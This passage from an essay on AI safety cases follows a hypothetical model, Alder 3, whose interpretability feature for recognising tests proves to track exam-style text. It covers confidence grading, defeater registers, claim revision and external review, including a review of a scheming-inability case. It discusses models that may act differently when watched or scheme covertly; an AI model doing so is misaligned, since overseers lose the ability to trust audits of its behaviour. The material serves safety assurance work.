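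Assessors may accept a doubt they cannot remove if they can show that the risk from it is negligible. Uncertainty about whether the activation threshold of 4.0 hides a few weak activations might be acceptable, but a 40 per cent chance that the label is wrong would not. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider how many doubts of the same kind there are, since hundreds of minor warnings may matter where a few would not.

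### Grades, thresholds and counts

GRADE, a system widely used in medicine, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low instead of giving a percentage. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five weaknesses, and they can raise it for observational evidence, for instance if the effect is very large. In an early version of GRADE, "high" meant that further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. Readers of a safety case would also want to know how likely a label is to be revised.

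| Reason to lower the rating | Medical example | Alder 3 label |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they had received | A researcher replaced the language model's label with one that suited the safety argument better |
| Inconsistency | Trials of the same drug disagree | The feature was also active on 17 of 20 school quizzes |
| Indirectness | Doctors use trials in adults to treat children | The team checked the label on benchmark questions but relies on it for realistic tasks |
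| Imprecision | The trials had few patients | No serious problem, with 400 prompts in the check |
| Publication bias | Companies did not publish unfavourable trials | No sign of a problem, since the record lists all nine settings |

By analogy, evidence from interventions could start at high and evidence from correlations at low. Even if the Alder 3 label started at high because of the amplification experiment, one reduction for each of the first three weaknesses would take it to very low. The developer might still think the label is more likely right than wrong, because the grade describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Grades are therefore awkward to use in a calculation, but readers can see what is wrong with the evidence and what would improve it.

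GRADE also rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Doctors may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient would otherwise die. Similarly, a developer could sensibly keep running a monitor that uses little compute even if its label is doubtful, without treating the absence of alerts as evidence of safety.

Mahale proposes a numerical threshold for circuit claims in regulatory documents. The developer lists every analysis that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each choice, and uses fixed, published code to turn each result into a statement. A claim is fit to file if:

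modal share ≥ 1 − *α*

Here *α* is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, at least 80 per cent of the analyses must produce the same statement. The main GPT-2 statement reached 41 per cent and the vaguest version, which had only two possible forms, reached 73 per cent, so both failed.

This rule spares the regulator from deciding which analysis is correct, but the result depends on which analyses the developer lists. In seven of the nine Alder 3 settings, the closest feature was active in no more than 10 per cent of audit conversations. That share, 78 per cent, is just short of the threshold. If the developer dismissed one of the other two settings as indefensible, the share would rise to seven out of eight, or 88 per cent, and the claim would pass. Developers should therefore fix the list before they see any results, as Mahale did.

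Passing would also not show that the label is right. All nine settings used the same benchmark questions, so their results could agree on a feature that tracks exam format. The rule is a good test of whether a measurement would repeat, but it can't be used to answer the other two questions.

A simpler method is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the notation *x*|*y*, which means that *x* of the argument's *y* defeaters have been resolved. If reviewers raised six doubts about the Alder 3 label and the team resolved two, the developer would report 2|6. This shows how much work remains, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. A developer that looked less carefully and found only the two easy doubts could resolve both and report 2|2.

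### The objection of false precision

Many safety engineers distrust numerical confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anybody could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. Barrett and colleagues also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that proposed methods could give implausible results and that their inventors usually supported them with examples instead of experiments.

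Numbers can also mislead decision-makers. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. The Alder 3 calculation is open to the same criticism, because its inputs are guesses and "5.5 per cent" looks far more exact than it is.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers interpreted the assessment "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. A number at least makes such a disagreement visible. They recommend using probabilities alongside logical checks and the search for defeaters, never in place of them. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to obtain, but thought that trying to produce them could improve a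 safety case.

The reply is convincing if developers publish ranges and show their assumptions. Raising the chance that the Alder 3 label is right from 30 to 90 per cent lowers the risk from 7.8 to 3.0 per cent. Keeping that chance at 60 per cent but raising the 0.18 to 0.45, because a recognised test might not activate the feature, gives a risk of 7.2 per cent. The developer learns that it should investigate both assumptions, which is more useful than the figure of 5.5 per cent. It could then answer the three questions separately in the safety case.

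| Question | Entry for Alder 3 |
|---|---|
| Would the measurement repeat? | Probably, for similar conversations (1 to 4% active). Less certain for other settings, since two of nine gave more than 10% |
| Is the label right? | Perhaps 60%, with a plausible range of 30 to 90%. The evidence is very weak for realistic tests |
| Does the claim bear on safety? | It lowers the chance that the audit is misleading from 10% to somewhere between 3 and 8% |

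Few labels need this much work. Aviation standards require less evidence for software whose failure would do less harm. Similarly, a developer could state its confidence in a "sarcasm" label in a few words if an error in that label would do little harm.

### Should a safety case depend on interpretability?

The limits of testing are a strong reason to want interpretability in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if assessors know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of running as long again without failing. Showing by tests alone that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. Regulators can certify aircraft because engineers understand the design well enough to expect few serious faults before testing begins. Nobody designed the internals of Alder 3, and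 good behaviour in 400 conversations is weak evidence of how it will behave in the next million.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that interpretability will provide that understanding. In 2025 he compared the goal to a highly precise and accurate MRI of a model, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him it had a real chance of success. Grosse's sketch shows how a safety case might use such a tool, though Grosse did not think it succeeded as it stood.

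Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is more sceptical. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that current approaches are unlikely to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, because the methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check the results against, and it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deception. He recommended combining several imperfect methods rather than relying on behavioural tests, which a capable enough model could evade. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes". In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's move away from full reverse-engineering towards tasks on which it could test whether a method helped.

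A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* objected that complete understanding might be unnecessary, because researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might hide deception. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they address. The proposal may be sound in principle, but developers can't use it yet.

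Barez and colleagues took a position close to Nanda's in November 2026. They wrote that developers should not count mechanistic analysis as sufficient evidence and should combine it with behavioural and adversarial testing. They also expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss. They want developers who report a negative finding to state how much of the model they searched. For example, a developer should report that it found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring tenth of components and connections, not that no such circuit exists.

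The disagreement is mainly about what interpretability might become, since neither Amodei nor Grosse claimed that existing methods could support a safety case alone. For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about claims of absence, such as "the model is not planning sabotage". Positive findings are easier to use, because a transcript that shows deception is evidence however the feature that led to it is labelled.

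A developer can check whether a safety case depends on a claim, even one called "supplementary", by removing the claim and recalculating the risk. The finding about one Alder 3 feature, for example, affects how much the whole audit is worth as evidence. Without that finding, the chance that the audit is misleading is 10 per cent. If the developer accepts a risk of up to 12 per cent, it can still release the model. If its limit is 5 per cent, the safety case depends on the finding, and the developer would have to be at least 66 per cent sure of the feature's label before relying on it.

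## What to do when a claim is revised

A developer can plan for revisions before it releases a model. Suppose the Alder 3 safety case lets the model work as an agent without supervision if the chance that the audit is misleading is at most 8 per cent, and take part in ordinary conversations if it is at most 12 per cent. The limit for conversations is higher because a person who reads every answer can catch some of the harm. The developer gave its label, "recognises that it is being tested", a 60 per cent chance of being right. On that basis, it estimated a 5.5 per cent chance that the audit was misleading, so it released the model for both uses.

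On 5 October 2026, an outside auditor objects that the feature may respond only to exam questions. The developer should then take seven steps:

1. Receive the challenge and record it.
2. Classify the revision.
3. Find every argument that relies on the claim.
4. Recompute the risk.
5. Decide whether the conditions for using the model still hold.
6. Publish the change.
7. Notify everyone who relied on the claim.

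A manager has to search for the affected arguments before making a decision. One who starts by asking whether the mistake is serious will answer from memory and may forget a use of the claim that nobody has looked at for months.

### Receiving and classifying a challenge

Outsiders lack access to the model, so they can rarely prove that a label is wrong. The developer should therefore accept any challenge that names a claim, gives a reason to doubt it and, if possible, suggests a test. If it required less, it would receive complaints too vague to investigate. *Defeater Cards* notes that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and offers a template that prompts for details. One completed card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that extra sensors made detection more reliable. According to the card, badly calibrated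 sensors can reinforce one another's errors. It also lists the weather conditions in which this happened and the risk that would remain after a fix, so an engineer could use it to design a test.

A developer with many open challenges has to choose an order. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues start with challenges to the logic of the argument, followed by those that would require wide changes. They rank the rest by a score:

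priority = (probability that the challenge is right + impact) / effort

Impact is the gain in confidence in the conclusion if the challenge turns out to be wrong. In the paper's example, a challenge with a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6 scores 1.38. Another, with 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8, scores 0.85. Impact adds little to these scores, which would be 1.25 and 0.81 without it. Developers can give impact more weight, and they should for interpretability claims. Otherwise, a challenge to a "sarcasm" label that takes little effort could come ahead of a more laborious challenge to the label the audit relies on.

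The auditor of Alder 3 tests the label on the developer's own computers. The feature is active on 184 of 200 ordinary requests when they are rewritten as exam questions, and on 2 of the 200 in their original wording. The auditor also runs 1,000 new realistic tasks and finds 50 conversations in which Alder 3 writes that it is being tested. The feature is active in only 3 of those 50. The developer narrows the label to "text that looks like an exam question".

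Classifying a revision tells the developer how much of the old claim it can keep and where to look for damage.

| Kind of revision | What the safety case can still use | What to recheck first |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | The old measurements, under the new label | Lists of monitored features |
| Narrowing | The claim within its new range | Uses outside that range |
| Several mechanisms | The claim that this mechanism contributes | Claims that a behaviour is absent |
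| Faulty method | Nothing, until another method confirms the claim | Other claims from the same method |
| Refutation | Nothing | Past decisions that relied on the claim |

The narrowed Alder 3 label could still help the developer find exam questions in its training data. But the audit consisted of realistic tasks, which are outside the label's new range.

### A register of defeaters

The developer needs one place to record challenges and their outcomes. Barrett and colleagues give an example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They tried their method on RobotCorp, an imaginary robot maker deciding whether to let an AI agent write its software. RobotCorp's safety case borrowed part of one published by Google DeepMind, including the assumption that oversight designed for human employees works equally well on AI.

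The team later withdrew this assumption without showing that it was false. Nobody had quantified it and no measurement could count for or against it, so it gave the safety case no support. The assumption remains in the text, marked "Withdrawn", with references to the claim that replaced it and to the reason. A developer could withdraw a feature label on the same grounds, without proving that the feature represents something else.

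The register lists 18 defeaters, each with its target, status and severity. The defeater aimed at the withdrawn assumption remains in it, marked "superseded". A second table explains what became of ten defeaters that bore on this part of the argument. Four lapsed because they attacked only the old assumption, and a fifth lapsed in part. The team deferred three, assigned one to another part of the safety case, and left one untreated because it belonged to a different branch. Recording what happened to each defeater guards against dropping every objection along with the old claim, when some may apply equally to its replacement.

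RobotCorp's safety case was an unfinished exercise, and its register has weaknesses that a developer should avoid. The statuses include "open", "open, acknowledged", "acknowledged, unresolved" and "addressed, unresolved", which makes it hard to count the unresolved defeaters. A short fixed list would be better, such as open, upheld, dismissed and accepted as a remaining risk. The Alder 3 entry would then change from "open" on 5 October to "upheld" on 16 October. The register also has no columns for the date or for who found the defeater, both of which *Defeater Cards* covers.

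A register can also mislead if a team fills it with minor problems and leaves out the serious ones, which *Defeater Cards* calls "defeater hacking". Outside challenges make this harder, as long as the developer has to record every challenge that meets the required standard.

### Finding the affected arguments

A developer can follow the links in a safety argument upwards from whatever has changed. Jaradat and Graydon (2014) note in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* that engineers have traditionally done this by hand. *ACCESS* (2024) cites a study in which some engineers had no record of the links.

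*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that traces the differences between two versions of a system into the safety case and marks each part for revision, rechecking or reuse. For Alder 3, it would mark everything for reuse, because only the developer's knowledge has changed and the model is the same. The developer therefore has to enter the label itself as the changed item, and the algorithm can then apply the same three marks.

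| Item | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The audit reflects ordinary behaviour" | Revise | It used the feature's low activity as evidence |
| "Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely" | Recheck | It depends on the claim above |
| Another feature, labelled "suspects a hidden evaluator" | Recheck | The team found it with the same benchmark questions |
| "The feature was active in 8 of 400 conversations" | Reuse | The count does not depend on the label |

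If no claim connected the two features, searching the argument alone would miss the other one. The developer finds it through the provenance records, which list the data behind each label.

### Dynamic safety cases

Developers can automate part of this work. In a dynamic safety case, they store the argument in a form that software can check, add safety performance indicators like those for self-driving cars, and set triggers that reopen a claim when an indicator crosses its threshold or the system changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes one version, in which engineers tag the claims that will need new evidence or monitoring and estimate the resources that new evidence would take. A software update or a persistent alert reopens the tagged claims. Software reruns the checks that need few resources, people handle the complex or high-impact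 ones, and each renewed claim gets a new version number. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) reduces the work further by separating the claims that a change affects directly from those it affects only indirectly. Checks on the directly affected claims always run again.

A good indicator for Alder 3 would require the feature to be active in at least 80 per cent of conversations in which the model writes that it is being tested. The feature was active in only three of 50 such conversations, so this indicator would have triggered an alert immediately, but the developer would have needed to doubt the label to think of it. A more obvious indicator would be the share of all audit conversations in which the feature is active, with an alert above, say, 10 per cent. That alert would never have sounded, because the audit contained no exam questions.

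*Defeater Cards* makes a related criticism, that triggers specified in advance do not cover changes of context. For example, Devbunova's finding that a probe meant to detect tests had learned their format should prompt every developer with a similar label to reconsider it, but a trigger that only monitors the developer's own model would not fire. People also have to judge what the feature stands for, how much risk is acceptable, and whether the argument was sound to begin with, because software that keeps an argument up to date will not fix one that was bad from the start.

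### Recomputing the risk and deciding

Without the feature's low activity as evidence, the estimated chance of a misleading audit rises from 5.5 back to 10 per cent. The developer can't avoid this by keeping the old label with lower confidence. The estimate would stay within the 8 per cent limit only if the old label had at least a 27 per cent chance of being right, and given the auditor's results, that chance is close to zero.

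Even 10 per cent may be too low. In 5 per cent of the auditor's tasks, Alder 3 wrote that it was being tested, and it may have recognised other tests without writing so. The developer made its original estimate before it knew this. Removing faulty evidence returns the risk estimate to its earlier value only if the investigation has found nothing else that affects it.

At 10 per cent, conversations remain within their limit but unsupervised work does not. On 19 October the developer pauses that work and begins to compare Alder 3's behaviour in the audit with its behaviour in real conversations. Suppose the comparison has a 90 per cent chance of finding no important difference if the audit is representative, and a 30 per cent chance if it is misleading. If it finds none, the risk becomes:

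(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 3.6 per cent

Unsupervised work could then resume. If the comparison finds a difference, the same calculation gives 44 per cent, and the developer would have to stop the conversations too. The developer sets a deadline of 18 November for the result. These decisions are fairly easy because the limits were already in place.

### The changed record and the notice

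The developer links the new record to the old one and keeps both readable. These are the fields that changed.

| Field | Version 1, 20 June 2026 | Version 2, 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Feature 20,417 is active when Alder 3 recognises that it is being tested | Feature 20,417 is active on text that looks like an exam question |
| Known exceptions | Active on 17 of 20 school quizzes | Inactive on 20 of 200 benchmark questions |
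| Arguments that rely on the claim | "The audit reflects ordinary behaviour" | None |
| Status | In use | Narrowed |
| Reason for the change | | Active on 184 of 200 requests rewritten as exam questions, but in only 3 of 50 conversations in which Alder 3 wrote that it was being tested |
| Finder | | Outside auditor, 5 October 2026 |

The school quizzes are no longer exceptions, because they fit the new label. If the developer had overwritten version 1, a reader of an earlier outside review could not tell why the reviewer had found the audit convincing. Keeping the old version also protects the developer, since it shows what the company knew at the time. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording contributors' expertise but not their identity, to protect their privacy. Finders who want credit should still be able to be named.

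A notice for people who will never open the record can be short:

> **Correction to the Alder 3 safety case, 20 October 2026.** We were wrong to say that feature 20,417 was active when Alder 3 recognised that it was being tested. An outside auditor discovered the mistake. The feature responds to text that looks like an exam question, so its low activity in our audit (8 of 400 conversations) does not show that the audit reflects Alder 3's ordinary behaviour. Our estimate of the chance that the audit is misleading has risen from 5.5 to at least 10 per cent, which is above our limit for unsupervised agents, so we have paused that use. Conversations can continue while we collect new evidence, which we will publish by 18 November. We ask anyone who has cited the 8 in 400 figure or uses this feature in a monitor to recheck their work and tell us what they found. The original record is still available.

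The developer sends the notice to reviewers who cited the figure, to customers who run Alder 3 as an agent, and to any regulator the law requires it to tell. The developer asks recipients to reply because many would otherwise do nothing, as happens with retracted clinical trials.

### What reviewers should ask before release

Reviewers can make later revisions easier. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). It reasoned that the model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities.

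The reviewers recommend asking which decision a safety case supports. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to approve a release or had published it only as research. If somebody later overturned one of its claims, outsiders would not know which decision to reopen. Reviewers should also ask how long the argument will hold and what would invalidate it. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold into the near future, but developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the model supposedly lacked, such as planning, because they make a model more useful.

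Another recommendation is to list every defeater and require a risk assessment for any that remain. DeepMind openly identified several weaknesses but did not estimate the risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable. Reviewers should identify routes to harm and the weakest parts of the argument before reading the developer's assessment, so that they don't anchor on it. They should do this separately at first, then compare findings.

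Reviewers can also construct counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. DeepMind's argument relied on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers countered with the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike update meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim.

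The reviewers praised DeepMind's argument as unusually explicit and judged it by the standards for a real deployment decision, which it may never have been meant to meet. They completed only one round of review, so this does not show whether a developer would revise its safety case well in response. But their questions would have helped with Alder 3. If a reviewer had asked in June which result would make the developer abandon the label, somebody might have proposed the auditor's test four months earlier.

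### Whether to suspend a disputed claim at once

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al.) applies the Assurance 2.0 method, under which a claim counts as unsupported until the developer has dealt with every defeater against it. Every claim that rests on it also counts as unsupported, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. Taken literally, this means the auditor's first email left Alder 3 without a valid safety case.

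That rule is right for an argument but too blunt for a model already in use. A competitor could halt a product by sending a plausible letter challenging a claim, and a developer that expected this would make challenges harder to submit. Waiting for the investigation to finish before acting is also dangerous. The owner of the Fukushima plant was still waiting for a review of its tsunami estimates when the 2011 tsunami hit.

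A better rule is to set the claim aside immediately but restrict the model only if the risk is too high. Once a challenge meets the bar, the developer marks the claim "disputed", stops citing it in new documents and recomputes the risk without it. If the risk stays within the limit, the investigation can proceed as normal. If the risk exceeds the limit, as with Alder 3, the developer takes precautions that are easy to reverse, such as refusing new customers for unsupervised work, and has two weeks to resolve the dispute. If it is still unresolved by then, the developer treats the claim as withdrawn. Two weeks may be too long for a monitor that guards against catastrophe, so the developer should add a second safeguard on the first day.

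### Who decides

The people who made a claim know the most about it but would like to keep it, and the manager responsible for the product has a commercial reason to agree with them. Barrett and colleagues compare people who write safety cases to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as somebody argues the other side. They recommend having people from elsewhere in the company challenge the case, followed by outside reviewers.

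The people who wrote the Alder 3 label should therefore present the evidence, while an internal challenger who did not work on the safety case classifies the revision. A named senior manager then decides what happens to the model. If the safety case depends on the claim, either the challenger or the manager should be able to suspend the claim without the other's approval, but reinstating it should require an outside reviewer's agreement. Suspension should be easier than reinstatement because a mistaken suspension loses a few weeks of business, while a mistaken reinstatement could hide a dangerous model. The challenger should have to give written reasons, so that nobody can use the power to suspend casually.

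The manager also has to understand what depends on the claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes a simple test in which an expert changes one assumption and the decision-maker writes down the consequences before seeing the answer. The team has not yet tried it, but the Alder 3 version would be easy to mark, because the correct answer is that unsupervised work has to stop if the label fails.

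### Revisions that favour the developer

Some revisions make a model look safer. For example, a developer might find that a feature labeled "guilt" responds to any apology. The developer should correct such labels too, because false alarms waste reviewers' time and can keep a useful model off the market.

A developer can bias a safety case by choosing which labels to recheck. Suppose 50 labels suggest that a model is dangerous, 50 suggest that it is safe, and 10 in each group are wrong. A developer that rechecks only the worrying labels will remove 10 false alarms and leave 10 false reassurances. The safety case is then biased toward finding the model safe, even though every correction was accurate.

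Whenever a developer rechecks a worrying label, it should also recheck a randomly chosen reassuring one, apply the same standard of evidence and publish both results. This roughly doubles the work, but only for labels that a safety case relies on. The developer should also wait for an outsider to replicate a favourable finding before it relaxes any safeguard.

### Models already released

If a claim fails, a developer that runs Alder 3 on its own servers can restrict the model within hours. If customers have downloaded the weights, the developer can only warn them and perhaps offer a replacement. Developers should therefore demand stronger evidence for a claim before they release weights.

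Switching customers back to an older model is not necessarily safer. Alder 2 may have passed its audit based on the same kind of label, in which case its safety case needs the same correction. Suddenly withdrawing a model can also cause harm, for example if a hospital uses it to schedule operations. Separate limits for different uses, like those for Alder 3, let the developer stop the riskiest uses first.

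Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. RobotCorp's register lists this problem as a separate defeater, because suspending a coding agent has no effect on code in robots that customers have already bought. The Alder 3 developer should search its logs from June to October for harm that the faulty claim might have led it to overlook, starting with unsupervised sessions. It should also keep correcting the safety cases of retired models if newer safety cases cite them.

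### Protecting those who correct themselves

Developers should publish the number of claims they rechecked beside the number they changed. Suppose one developer rechecks 200 labels and corrects 20, while another rechecks 10 and corrects 2. The first has an error rate of 10 per cent and the second has one of 20 per cent, but a journalist who counts only corrections will conclude that the first is less reliable because it published ten times as many.

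Employees will hide mistakes if mistakes damage their careers. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues recommend a no-blame culture, and suggest naming the organisation as the author of a safety case because the organisation, not any individual, takes responsibility for the release. A developer could also reward staff for finding errors in their own claims, and should never make a bonus depend on a label staying unchanged.

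Protection needs limits, or a developer could publish careless claims and correct them later without penalty. Regulators and customers can set those limits by asking what the developer knew and how quickly it acted. The Alder 3 developer stated its doubts about the label in June, restricted the model within two weeks of the challenge and published the correction the next day. A company that discovered the same error in June but waited for an outsider to find it would deserve a penalty, even if its notice were identical.
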